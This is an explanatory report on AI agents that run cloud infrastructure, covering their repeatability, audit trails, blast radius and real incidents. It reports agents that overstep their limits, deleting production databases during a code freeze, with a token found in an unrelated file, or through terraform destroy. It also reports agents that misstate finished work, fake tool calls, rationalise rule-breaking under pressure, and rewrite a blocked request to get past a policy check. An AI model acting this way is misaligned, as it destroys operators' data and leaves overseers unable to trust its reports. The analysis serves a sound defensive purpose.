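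*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased way to estimate, from a few runs, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k observed runs that contain a success. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k is 2, nine of the ten possible pairs contain a success, so the estimate is 0.9. Putting the observed success rate, p = 0.6, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 0.84.

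The formula p^k also assumes that attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often are not. An average over many tasks can also mislead, because some tasks are much harder than others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application. An attempt passed only if the final records were right and the agent had changed nothing else. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and got 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard, p^k would have predicted 0.03%. The model evidently does nearly half the tasks very reliably, and its failures are concentrated in the rest.

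Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, passed 57.4% of single attempts, nine points fewer than Opus 5, but solved only 17.6% of the tasks on every attempt. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% on every attempt. A buyer who compared only the single-attempt scores would badly underestimate how much more consistent Opus 5 is than the other two.

A company can use this pattern to decide which tasks to give an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. The tasks it solves only on some runs are the most dangerous on a live system, because one successful trial may persuade a team to trust the agent with work it often gets wrong. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were solved at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them were solved every time.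 The rate of inconsistency also differed between sets of repeated runs with the same configuration, with Claude Sonnet's results varying on 25.3% of the tasks in one set and 46.0% in another.

Agents behaved more consistently in other tests. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten locally hosted models five times on tasks with particle physics software, and 82.5% of the model and task pairs either passed every time or failed every time. But consistent results have little value if they are wrong. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

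Models are also inconsistent when they write infrastructure code. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) found Claude 3.7 Sonnet more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, all from 2025. Inconsistency does less harm here because the pipeline applies the same draft that the team reviewed, even if the model might have written a different one on another day.

The evidence is weaker for repairs to live infrastructure. Fu and colleagues gave each agent three attempts per task at each reasoning setting, and they acknowledge that so few attempts leave wide margins of error. Even ten attempts would leave much uncertainty, because an agent that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding all ten times.

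### Human operators vary too

Supporters of direct operation reply that human engineers aren't deterministic either. Two engineers who get the partner's request at 3 a.m. may well write different rules, and the same engineer may do so on different nights. The objection is fair, so an agent isn't unfit for the work simply because it might act differently next time.

However, companies already had to deal with people doing the same task differently, and they did so in large part by having engineers write reviewed infrastructure code instead of making changes by hand. If agents vary as engineers do, it makes sense to have them write reviewed infrastructure code too.

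It isn't clear whether agents or people vary more when they repeat a task. Yagubyan, Rabanser and colleagues, and Li and colleagues compared models with one another and didn't ask people to repeat the tasks. Human administrators did far better than automated systems in the database test, but that test measured safe repairs, not consistency across repeated attempts.

Agents are easier to test repeatedly than engineers, who would remember their earlier attempts. A team can run an agent a hundred times on fresh copies of a system and count the failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum consistency score before an agent moves from a trial to production. The team would have to measure consistency again whenever the vendor changes the model.

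An agent that is as reliable as an engineer on each change, but makes ten times as many changes, will make about ten times as many mistakes.

### Turning a transcript into a script

A team doesn't need the agent to make the same decision twice if it saves what the agent did the first time. The transcript of the 3 a.m. session contains a failed call that used the firewall's name, a query that found its ID, and the command that worked. An engineer, or the agent itself, can drop the failed call and turn the other two into a script:

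```
GROUP_ID=$(aws ec2 describe-security-groups \
    --filters Name=group-name,Values=payments \
    --query 'SecurityGroups[0].GroupId' --output text)

aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
    --group-id "$GROUP_ID" \
    --protocol tcp \
    --port 443 \
    --cidr 203.0.113.25/32
```

The script looks up the ID each time instead of copying it from the transcript, so it still works after someone rebuilds the firewall. To be idempotent, it also needs a condition, like the one in the PHP script, that skips the last command if the rule already exists. After that, anyone can run it without a language model.

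The script can't adapt to system changes its author didn't foresee. AWS lets two networks each have a security group called "payments", so if the company has added a second network with its own "payments" group since the incident, the script uses whichever group AWS lists first. An agent that read the same list might have noticed both groups and asked which one the engineer meant. The partner may also have moved again. If its old address now belongs to someone else, the script would give the new owner access to the payments port and finish without an error.

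Timing also makes longer repairs hard to repeat. An agent may wait for a server to restart or a backlog of messages to clear before it gives the next command. The transcript records the commands and perhaps the delay, but a script that runs the commands one after another will run the next one too early.

The Terraform block for the same rule handles a rebuilt firewall better because it refers to `aws_security_group.payments`, and Terraform takes the current ID from its state file. But the block contains the same old address, and whoever reviews the plan has to notice that. If the agent were given the original request again, it would look at the system as it is now and might find the partner's new address, but it might also choose a different rule.

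A more careful script would check its assumptions before changing anything. This one could stop unless exactly one group matches the name and the address is still on the company's current list of partner servers. Teams can also save such scripts as workflows that check their inputs. Whoever writes the checks has to work out what the agent assumed that night, which is hard to do from a transcript that contains only the commands.

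## Can an auditor reconstruct what an agent did and why?

Suppose an auditor reviewing the payments firewall in June finds the partner's rule, which an agent added in January. Up to six records might explain it:

- the cloud provider's activity log, such as CloudTrail
- Terraform's state file, which doesn't record who changed a setting
- the commit and review history, including approvals
- the pipeline's logs, with the version of the code that ran, the plan and any errors
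- the agent's transcript
- the original request, which may be a chat message, a ticket or an automatic alert

A direct command leaves an auditor with at most the activity log, the transcript and the request. The table shows where the auditor would look under each method.

| Question | Direct command | Code change |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | CloudTrail has the credentials, which may be the engineer's. The transcript shows that an agent used them. | CloudTrail has the pipeline's role. The pipeline log leads to the commit and its author. |
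| What changed? | CloudTrail has the firewall's ID, the port and the address. | The commit and plan have the intended rule. CloudTrail has the call that the pipeline made. |
| When? | CloudTrail | CloudTrail for the change itself, the pull request for the edit and the approval |
| Why? | The original request and the transcript, if anyone kept them | The pull request's description and any ticket it links to |
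| On whose authority? | The original request. CloudTrail shows only that the credentials had permission. | The approval on the pull request |

An auditor can reconstruct what changed and when about equally well for one-off operations and infrastructure code. Finding out why a one-off change was made and who authorized it depends on someone keeping the request or the transcript, whereas a pull request normally records the reason and the authorization before the change happens.

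### What the cloud log contains

CloudTrail's entry for the direct command would look roughly like this, in abridged form:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-01-14T03:07:41Z",
  "eventSource": "ec2.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/OnCallAdmin/maria"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "198.51.100.7",
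  "requestParameters": {
    "groupId": "sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890",
    "ipPermissions": { ... 443 ... "203.0.113.25/32" ... }
  }
}
```

By June this entry would have dropped out of the default 90-day history. The auditor could still find it if the company had set up what AWS calls a trail, which continuously copies the log files to the company's own storage.

AWS writes this CloudTrail entry even if the agent logs nothing. Dortort's warning about missing audit trails is more accurate for Dortort's own example, a command that adds copies of an application running on Kubernetes. That command goes to the cluster rather than to AWS's API, so CloudTrail doesn't record it. The cluster can keep its own audit log, but the operator may have to turn it on. CloudTrail also doesn't record what an agent does after logging in to a server, such as editing a settings file.

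The entry has no field for the purpose of the change, but Google's equivalent log does. Google Cloud's *AuditLog* reference lists an optional "reason" that security systems use to attach audit information to a request. Another field records the resource's state before the change, which would let an auditor see what an agent overwrote. The reason field is useful only if the caller fills it in, and if the caller is an agent, it contains the agent's own explanation.

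### Was it a person or an agent?

The entry above doesn't show that an agent issued the command. It contains a role called `OnCallAdmin` and a session named after an engineer, Maria. AWS warned in April 2026 that developers often let agents use their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. The log then looks the same as if the developer had typed the command.

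AWS can mark some calls as coming from an agent. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. When a call goes through an MCP server that AWS manages, AWS attaches `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which is set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which holds the server's name. Access rules can use these values, so a company can let agents read stored files but not delete them. In *CloudTrail*, an AWS training exercise, users find the server's name in the log entries for their agents' calls.

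Callers can't fake the two values, because AWS adds them itself. If a company runs its own MCP server, the server's code has to add an equivalent marker, and an auditor has to trust that nobody has altered that code. If the agent runs AWS commands in a shell, as in the 3 a.m. example, the log has no marker, so a missing marker doesn't prove that a person made the change. A marker also identifies only the server, not the agent or model that used it.

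Several people and agents may also share one role. A company can require anyone who takes on the role to state a source identity, such as a user name. AWS says this can help determine who performed an action. The security company Red Canary found that the source identity stays attached when a session moves from one role to another, even if the caller doesn't repeat it. If the company gave its agent a separate role and required Maria's name as the source identity, the log entry would identify both of them. For outside vendors that act through temporary delegated access, AWS adds a field containing the vendor's account number.

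Google's log can record a history of delegation, starting with the user who made the original request. It also has a `callerAgent` object for information about an agent that makes a call, but according to Google's reference page, this object has no fields yet.

### From one request to many calls

Even the small 3 a.m. request produced three calls: a failed one, a query and the command that worked. Larger repairs, such as those in Clark and colleagues' simulated incidents, produce far more.

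CloudTrail's files don't list calls in order. An auditor can sort them by time, but that doesn't show which result led to which decision. The auditor also has to work out which calls belong together. AWS describes an investigation in which the same role, source address and recurring text connected the stages of an attack. That works less well when ten agents share a role and run on one machine, since their entries also have the same address. AWS's managed MCP server helps by recording a session ID with each call.

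The purpose of an operation is lost at the same point. Li and colleagues, who proposed a layer to coordinate agents' requests, explain that once a request becomes API calls, the caller still has the intent but the provider sees only the state of the resources. Their layer would store a history with each resource, showing who started each operation and why. Without such a history, engineers have to search through code commits, tickets and verbose logs, as Yang, Guan and colleagues describe. The logs also contain a lot of noise, such as records of resources that someone created and then deleted. Software can infer a likely purpose from the calls, but this doesn't show that anyone authorized the change.

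### What is missing from transcripts

The transcript is the best single record of a direct operation, but it is easy to lose or alter. It may be an ordinary file on the engineer's laptop. The engineer can edit that file, the application may delete it when clearing old sessions, and an agent with shell access may be able to change it. In a long incident, the one line that explains a rule may also be hard to find among hundreds of others.

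*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It reports that existing tools often omit retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents, or record them poorly. In its example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log leaves out that a policy check blocked the agent's first version, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second. Without those details, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy.

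They also show that one missing field can make a class of rules impossible to check. Suppose the payments company requires a second person to approve every new firewall rule. If its logs have no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the January change complied, however many other events the logs contain. If the field exists but is blank, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the change or the software failed to record the approval.

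Responsibility is harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. If an incident agent asks a network agent to open the port, a log of the network agent's API call doesn't show who started the task. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues partly recovered information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing.

### Do an agent's stated reasons explain its actions?

An auditor can learn much of the "why" without the model's explanation. The partner moved its server and an engineer asked for access, and both facts come from people. The model's reasons matter for choices the request left open, such as allowing 256 addresses instead of one, and they matter more when an alert rather than a person started the agent.

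Researchers often test the reasons a model gives by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they relied on it. Reasoning models still mention the hints they use more often than other models do.

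Written reasoning seems to be more reliable when the model needs it to get the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that support this, and a 2026 study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one step of the reasoning at a time. On five of six tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time, so it was using the steps. For most of the other models, removing a step had little effect. The tasks included judging the tone of a sentence and solving school mathematics problems, and o4-mini is now an old model, so the figures don't carry over to cloud operations. But adding a firewall rule is easy for a current model, so its written reasoning may have little influence on the result.

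*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents in calm conditions cited the rules to justify their decisions, but under pressure they treated the same rules as flexible and built explanations for what they had already decided to do. A company might get the second kind of explanation during an outage. A longer explanation isn't necessarily better. *Project Ariadne* (2026) found that longer reasoning didn't reliably have more influence on the answer. In one case, researchers made an agent start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, and it still reached almost the same conclusion as before, so the reasoning in between can't have produced that conclusion.

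Changing the input and running the model again gives better evidence of why a model acted than asking it for an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that does this, usually with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. An auditor reading only the transcript might well have attributed the invented name to carelessness.

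Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, which is cheap for an important incident. The auditor would need access to the same model and a copy of the tool results that model received, so the company has to keep both. Karvonen and colleagues worked mostly with open models, some of them small, and ran most of them without written reasoning. When they tested reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the visible reasoning. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions.

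### False reports of finished work

An agent's closing report is less reliable than the tool calls in its transcript, because the application records the calls as they happen and the model writes the report afterwards. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

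In a separate set of 339 such claims that agents admitted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings, but the page still requested 100 at a time. The agent had made the edit, so an auditor who confirmed only that would have believed the rest of the report.

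*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five reviews, including one of a Terraform configuration. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for a one-line firewall change.

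*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user reports of agents misstating what they had done, 10.3% of its collection. People post about failures more than successes, so these figures don't show how often agents do this.

Software can catch many false claims if the company has kept the transcript. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra structured checks based on the errors they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when they just asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector is useful for choosing which reports a person should read, but it misses about one in eight false or unsupported claims.

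### Is the trail left by code any better?

A commit shows what someone declared, which may differ from what ran. The pipeline may never have applied it, or the apply may have failed halfway, in which case Terraform leaves the completed changes in place. In one session that Yang, He and colleagues describe, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older commit and the new build hadn't started. In another session, the agent said its fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. An auditor therefore has to match the commit with the pipeline's log, and the log with CloudTrail.

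This matching is harder because a CloudTrail entry contains the pipeline's role, not the engineer's. If every team's changes go through the same role, the auditor has to match entries by time unless the pipeline puts each run's number in the session name. The author of a commit is also uncertain because Git takes the name from a local setting, so an agent on Maria's laptop normally commits under her name.

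The reason may be missing too. An auditor learns no more from a commit message that reads "update firewall" than from CloudTrail. If an agent wrote the pull request, its description is another report by a model and may also contain false claims. An approval proves only that someone clicked a button. If the reviewer is an agent, it may claim a complete review that it didn't do. In the results from Smyth and colleagues, agents that made this false claim missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

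Code still has an advantage, because an auditor can check the edit without relying on the explanation. If a change is described as allowing access from one address but the file contains `203.0.113.0/24`, the auditor can see the mistake in the pull request. If the agent ran a direct command instead, CloudTrail would record the same wrong address range, but only after the port had opened, and without the request alongside for comparison. Dortort similarly argues that an auditor who can read a Terraform plan needs different skills to judge a firewall change from an agent's reasoning.

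### Separate identities for agents

Several groups want every agent to have its own identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST took comments until April 2 on how to identify, authorize and audit agents, and on non-repudiation, which means that nobody can plausibly deny an action later. The goal, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is to trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who gave the agent permission. The project would adapt existing identity standards, which can identify an agent when it signs in but don't record what it does afterwards.

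*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier and a named human owner who is accountable for it. In the running example, the auditor could use the agent's identifier in a log entry to find its owner, even if Maria had left the company. The owner may not be the person who requested the change, so the log needs both names.

### What an agent log should record

The proposals differ in how much an agent log should include. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for tasks that one agent passes to another. The table fills in this record for an incident agent that asks a network agent to add the partner's rule.

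| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | when the event happened | 2026-01-14T03:07:41Z |
| `workflow_id` | the overall job | incident-4412 |
| `span_id` | this task's place in the job | span-09 |
| `parent_span_id` | the task that led to it | span-03 |
| `caller_agent_id` | the agent that asked | incident-agent |
| `callee_agent_id` | the agent that did the work | network-agent |
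| `task_id` | the task's identifier | task-117 |
| `skill_invoked` | the ability it used | add-firewall-rule |
| `authorization_scopes` | the permissions that applied | payments-firewall:write |
| `outcome` | completed, failed or rejected | completed |
| `duration_ms` | how long it took | 840 |
| `error_code` | the error, if any | none |

When one request turns into many calls, an auditor can follow the workflow and parent fields back to the start. But the record has no address or port, so an auditor could establish that the network agent added a firewall rule but not which one. The record also has no reason and no human name. The book says that logs must include a description of the task, but the sample has only an identifier for it.

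*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends much more extensive logging. Developers should build logs that capture an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and its reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The organization that deploys the agent should protect the logs, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. A rejected plan could show that the agent considered a wider range of addresses and decided against it. The record of that reasoning would still be the model's own account, so an auditor should trust the logged parameters more than the stated reasons.

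### Protecting the log from changes

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry without detection. An append-only log prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. A stronger log links its entries with hashes, which are short codes computed from data that change if the data change. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous hash:

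```
h(i) = H( entry(i), h(i-1) )
```

If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Git links its commits the same way. But someone who controls the whole log can change entry 5 and recompute every later hash. Nian and colleagues' highest level therefore adds digital signatures, which an outsider can check without trusting the system that produced the log. Another solution is to store the hashes where the log's owner can't rewrite them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this.

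Few agent systems keep tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Nian and colleagues found them in only two of the approaches they surveyed. *Right to History* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about popular agent frameworks. LangGraph, for example, can pause an agent for human approval, but the pause leaves no history that an outsider can verify.

A protected log can still contain false entries if the agent can influence what goes into it. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Software separate from the agent should therefore write the log. Nian and colleagues tested a checkpoint that intercepts each action before it runs and records it in a tamper-evident log. The checkpoint added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. For changes to cloud resources, an auditor can also compare the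 transcript with CloudTrail, which the agent can't edit unless someone has given it control over the company's logs.

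## How far can the damage from one change spread?

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor establish what a faulty change did, but it doesn't limit the damage. How far the damage spreads depends mainly on what the agent's credentials can reach, how quickly changes go out, whether anyone can undo them, what else relies on the changed resource, and whether someone first previews the change or tries it on a small part of the system. In the best-documented incidents, agents could destroy production systems because their credentials allowed it. In at least one of these, the agent used infrastructure code.

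### What sets the blast radius

An agent's credentials limit the damage it can do directly. Suppose the payments company gives its agent a credential that can only add and remove rules on the payments firewall. The agent's worst mistake would then be to open the service to the whole internet or cut off every partner. With the `OnCallAdmin` role, the agent could also delete the payments database. The limit depends on every credential the agent can find, including an old key in a file on the engineer's laptop.

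An agent's speed matters most when it repeats a mistake. If an engineer needs ten minutes to notice the problem, a person making one change a minute has made ten bad changes by then, and an agent making one a second has made 600. Speed makes little difference for a single destructive command, because the cloud provider deletes a database just as fast for a person as for an agent.

An engineer can remove a wrong firewall rule with one command, but can recover deleted data only if the provider waits before permanently deleting it or if there is a backup that the same command didn't also delete.

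Damage can also spread to systems the credential can't access. If the agent removes a firewall rule that looks unused but that a monthly accounting job relies on, the job will fail weeks later. Adam Gordon Bell, an engineer at the infrastructure code company Pulumi, gives the example of a changed default in a database schema. In the slides for *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, Bell writes that the agent "did everything right" and still broke production.

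A preview such as Terraform's plan would list the removed rule but not the accounting job. Bell recommends previews but warns that a change can look correct in advance and still fail because two networks don't connect or because something already on the system conflicts with it.

### A faulty change to 1,000 servers

Suppose an agent changes a setting on 1,000 identical web servers, and the new setting makes every server reject payments. If the agent changes them all at once, all 1,000 fail. In a staged rollout, the agent changes 1% of the servers, then 10%, then 100%, with a health check before each increase. The check might compare failed payments on the changed servers with failed payments on the rest. If the first check catches the fault, only 10 servers fail, and if only the second check catches it, 100 fail.

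If each check catches the fault with probability q, independently of the other, the expected number of failed servers is:

```
10q + 100q(1 - q) + 1000(1 - q)^2
```

| Chance that a check catches the fault | Failed servers, all at once | Expected failed servers, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 280 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 28 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 11 |

Assuming that the checks are independent is optimistic. If the first check misses the fault because it measures the wrong thing, the second will probably miss it for the same reason. In the worst case, where the second check never catches anything the first one missed, a 90% check leaves an expected 109 failed servers instead of 28.

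The middle stage helps catch faults that affect only some machines. If the change breaks 20 of the 1,000 servers because they have an older disk driver, there is an 18% chance that the first 10 servers include at least one of those 20, and an 88% chance that the first 100 do. Neither check will catch a slow fault, such as a log file that takes six hours to fill the disk, unless the team waits that long. But two 15-minute checks already delay every good change by half an hour, which may be too long during an outage.

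A team can make changes in stages with either method. A prepared workflow can run direct commands on ten servers and then pause, and a pipeline can apply Terraform code to one group of servers at a time. Terraform doesn't stage changes by itself, since one apply makes every change in the plan. The workflow or pipeline should run the health check itself, because agents in Fu and colleagues' tests often declared success before the service had recovered.

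A staged rollout doesn't help with a change that can't be divided, such as deleting a company's only database. In four of the five incidents that follow, an agent destroyed a single production database, so a staged rollout would have done little to prevent those four.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds and runs applications. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the production system.

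The agent ran its commands directly on the database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes it as semi-autonomous because Lemkin had given it the overall task, but it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes, but it still had write access. If the freeze had included restricting the agent to read-only access, the database would have rejected the commands.

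Lemkin's posts preserved parts of the conversation, including the agent's statement that it had run unauthorized commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. This statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as is any explanation a model writes afterwards. According to HackerNoon, a secondary source, the agent also said incorrectly that a rollback was impossible. An owner who believes such a statement may give up on data that the hosting company could restore.

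### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025 an AWS service that customers use to track their cloud costs stopped working in one region. Two months later the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to Reuters, the report said that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

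Amazon replied that a user error, specifically a misconfigured role, had caused the problem, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it too. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and a role with too much access would explain why AWS allowed the deletion. AWS would have blocked it if the role had been narrower. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But the role alone did no harm, and an engineer might well have tried a smaller repair before rebuilding the whole environment.

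Last Week in AWS, a newsletter often critical of the company, says that Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure code service, and that this happened in mainland China. Amazon's statement confirms neither detail. If the newsletter is right, the agent did the damage through infrastructure code.

Amazon reviews such events through an internal process called Correction of Error. Its public statement doesn't include the review, so outsiders can't check the sequence of events. Amazon didn't mention any lost data in the statement. It says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

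### DataTalks.Club and `terraform destroy`

On February 26, 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the entire production system behind DataTalks.Club's online data courses, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, describes the deletion in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev already managed the course platform with Terraform, and he added a second website to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude had advised him to keep the two apart. He had also just moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to create them all again. He noticed the long list of resources to be created and cancelled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

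Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicate resources with AWS commands and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then wrote that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner, and it ran `terraform destroy`.

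That command deletes every resource in the state file. With the newer file, it would have deleted the duplicates, but the agent had swapped in the old one, so it deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates.

Infrastructure code let the damage spread further in this case. To delete the duplicates by direct command, the agent had to name each one, and a wrong name would have deleted only one resource. `terraform destroy` doesn't require the agent to name resources, so one command can remove everything the code manages. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with auto-approve, so nobody had to confirm the list of deletions, which would have included the production database. A separate state file for each website would have limited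 the damage to one website.

The database's automatic snapshots disappeared with it. To get a quick response, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Other customers can't count on AWS having a hidden copy.

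AWS could tell Grigorev what the deletion request had covered. But the agent had swapped the state files on his laptop, so an auditor would need the agent's transcript to learn why cleaning up duplicates had removed the production system.

Grigorev now stores the state file in shared cloud storage and keeps some backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores a copy of the database and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that a command can still switch it off. Agents no longer run Terraform for him. In Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discussed why limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

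### PocketOS and the domain token

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. By his account, the agent then found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, which hosts PocketOS.

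Later reports differ on what kind of token it was. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) wrongly calls it an AWS key. Crane and Railway both call it a Railway token, and the request they both published went to Railway's own server.

Crane and Railway disagree about what the token should have been able to do. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he writes that every Railway token has full power. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that tokens could be restricted to as little as a single environment within a project, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious. A writer at The Daily WTF created a token to check and found that its scope depends on where in Railway the user creates it. No setting limits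 which operations a token allows.

Both sides are therefore partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, even the narrowest token for that job could delete production data.

Railway had a safeguard that would have made the mistake easy to reverse, but it didn't cover deletions through the API, which the agent used. If someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a staff member confirmed that the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

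PocketOS got its data back, although many retellings leave this out. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he could use was three months old, and rental companies were rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Cooper counts from the moment he and Crane connected, by which time the rental companies had been without their recent records for more than a day. Tom's Hardware (2026) dates Crane's post announcing the recovery to April 27.

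Crane wants hosting companies to demand a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a reply to a text message. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud providers' APIs have nothing like this, and it prefers narrow credentials that people store safely. The delay Railway chose has an advantage over both, because it works even if the credential is too broad and nobody is watching, and it doesn't break the automated scripts that use the API. The owner still has to notice within 48 hours, and the service may be down until they do.

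The surviving record includes the exact request, so it shows what happened more clearly than why. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Daily WTF points out that the model could produce this list simply because the rules were in its context. An auditor can use the list to confirm which rules the agent had received, but not to establish why it ignored them.

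### A comparison command that emptied a database

In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a website's production database in ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems with the site's content and data structure. The fullest retelling, in Russian, is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), whose title quotes the agent's admission ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

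The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through change files called migrations. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of the structure. To find out what the migrations produce, Prisma empties a scratch database, called the shadow database, and replays them there. The agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied all 22 production tables and began rebuilding them from outdated migrations. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, weren't in those migrations and disappeared completely.

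A rule that blocks commands with names like "delete" or "reset" would have missed this one, because its name suggests a harmless comparison. A hurried reviewer might have missed it too. A database account without permission to remove tables would have stopped the command regardless of its name.

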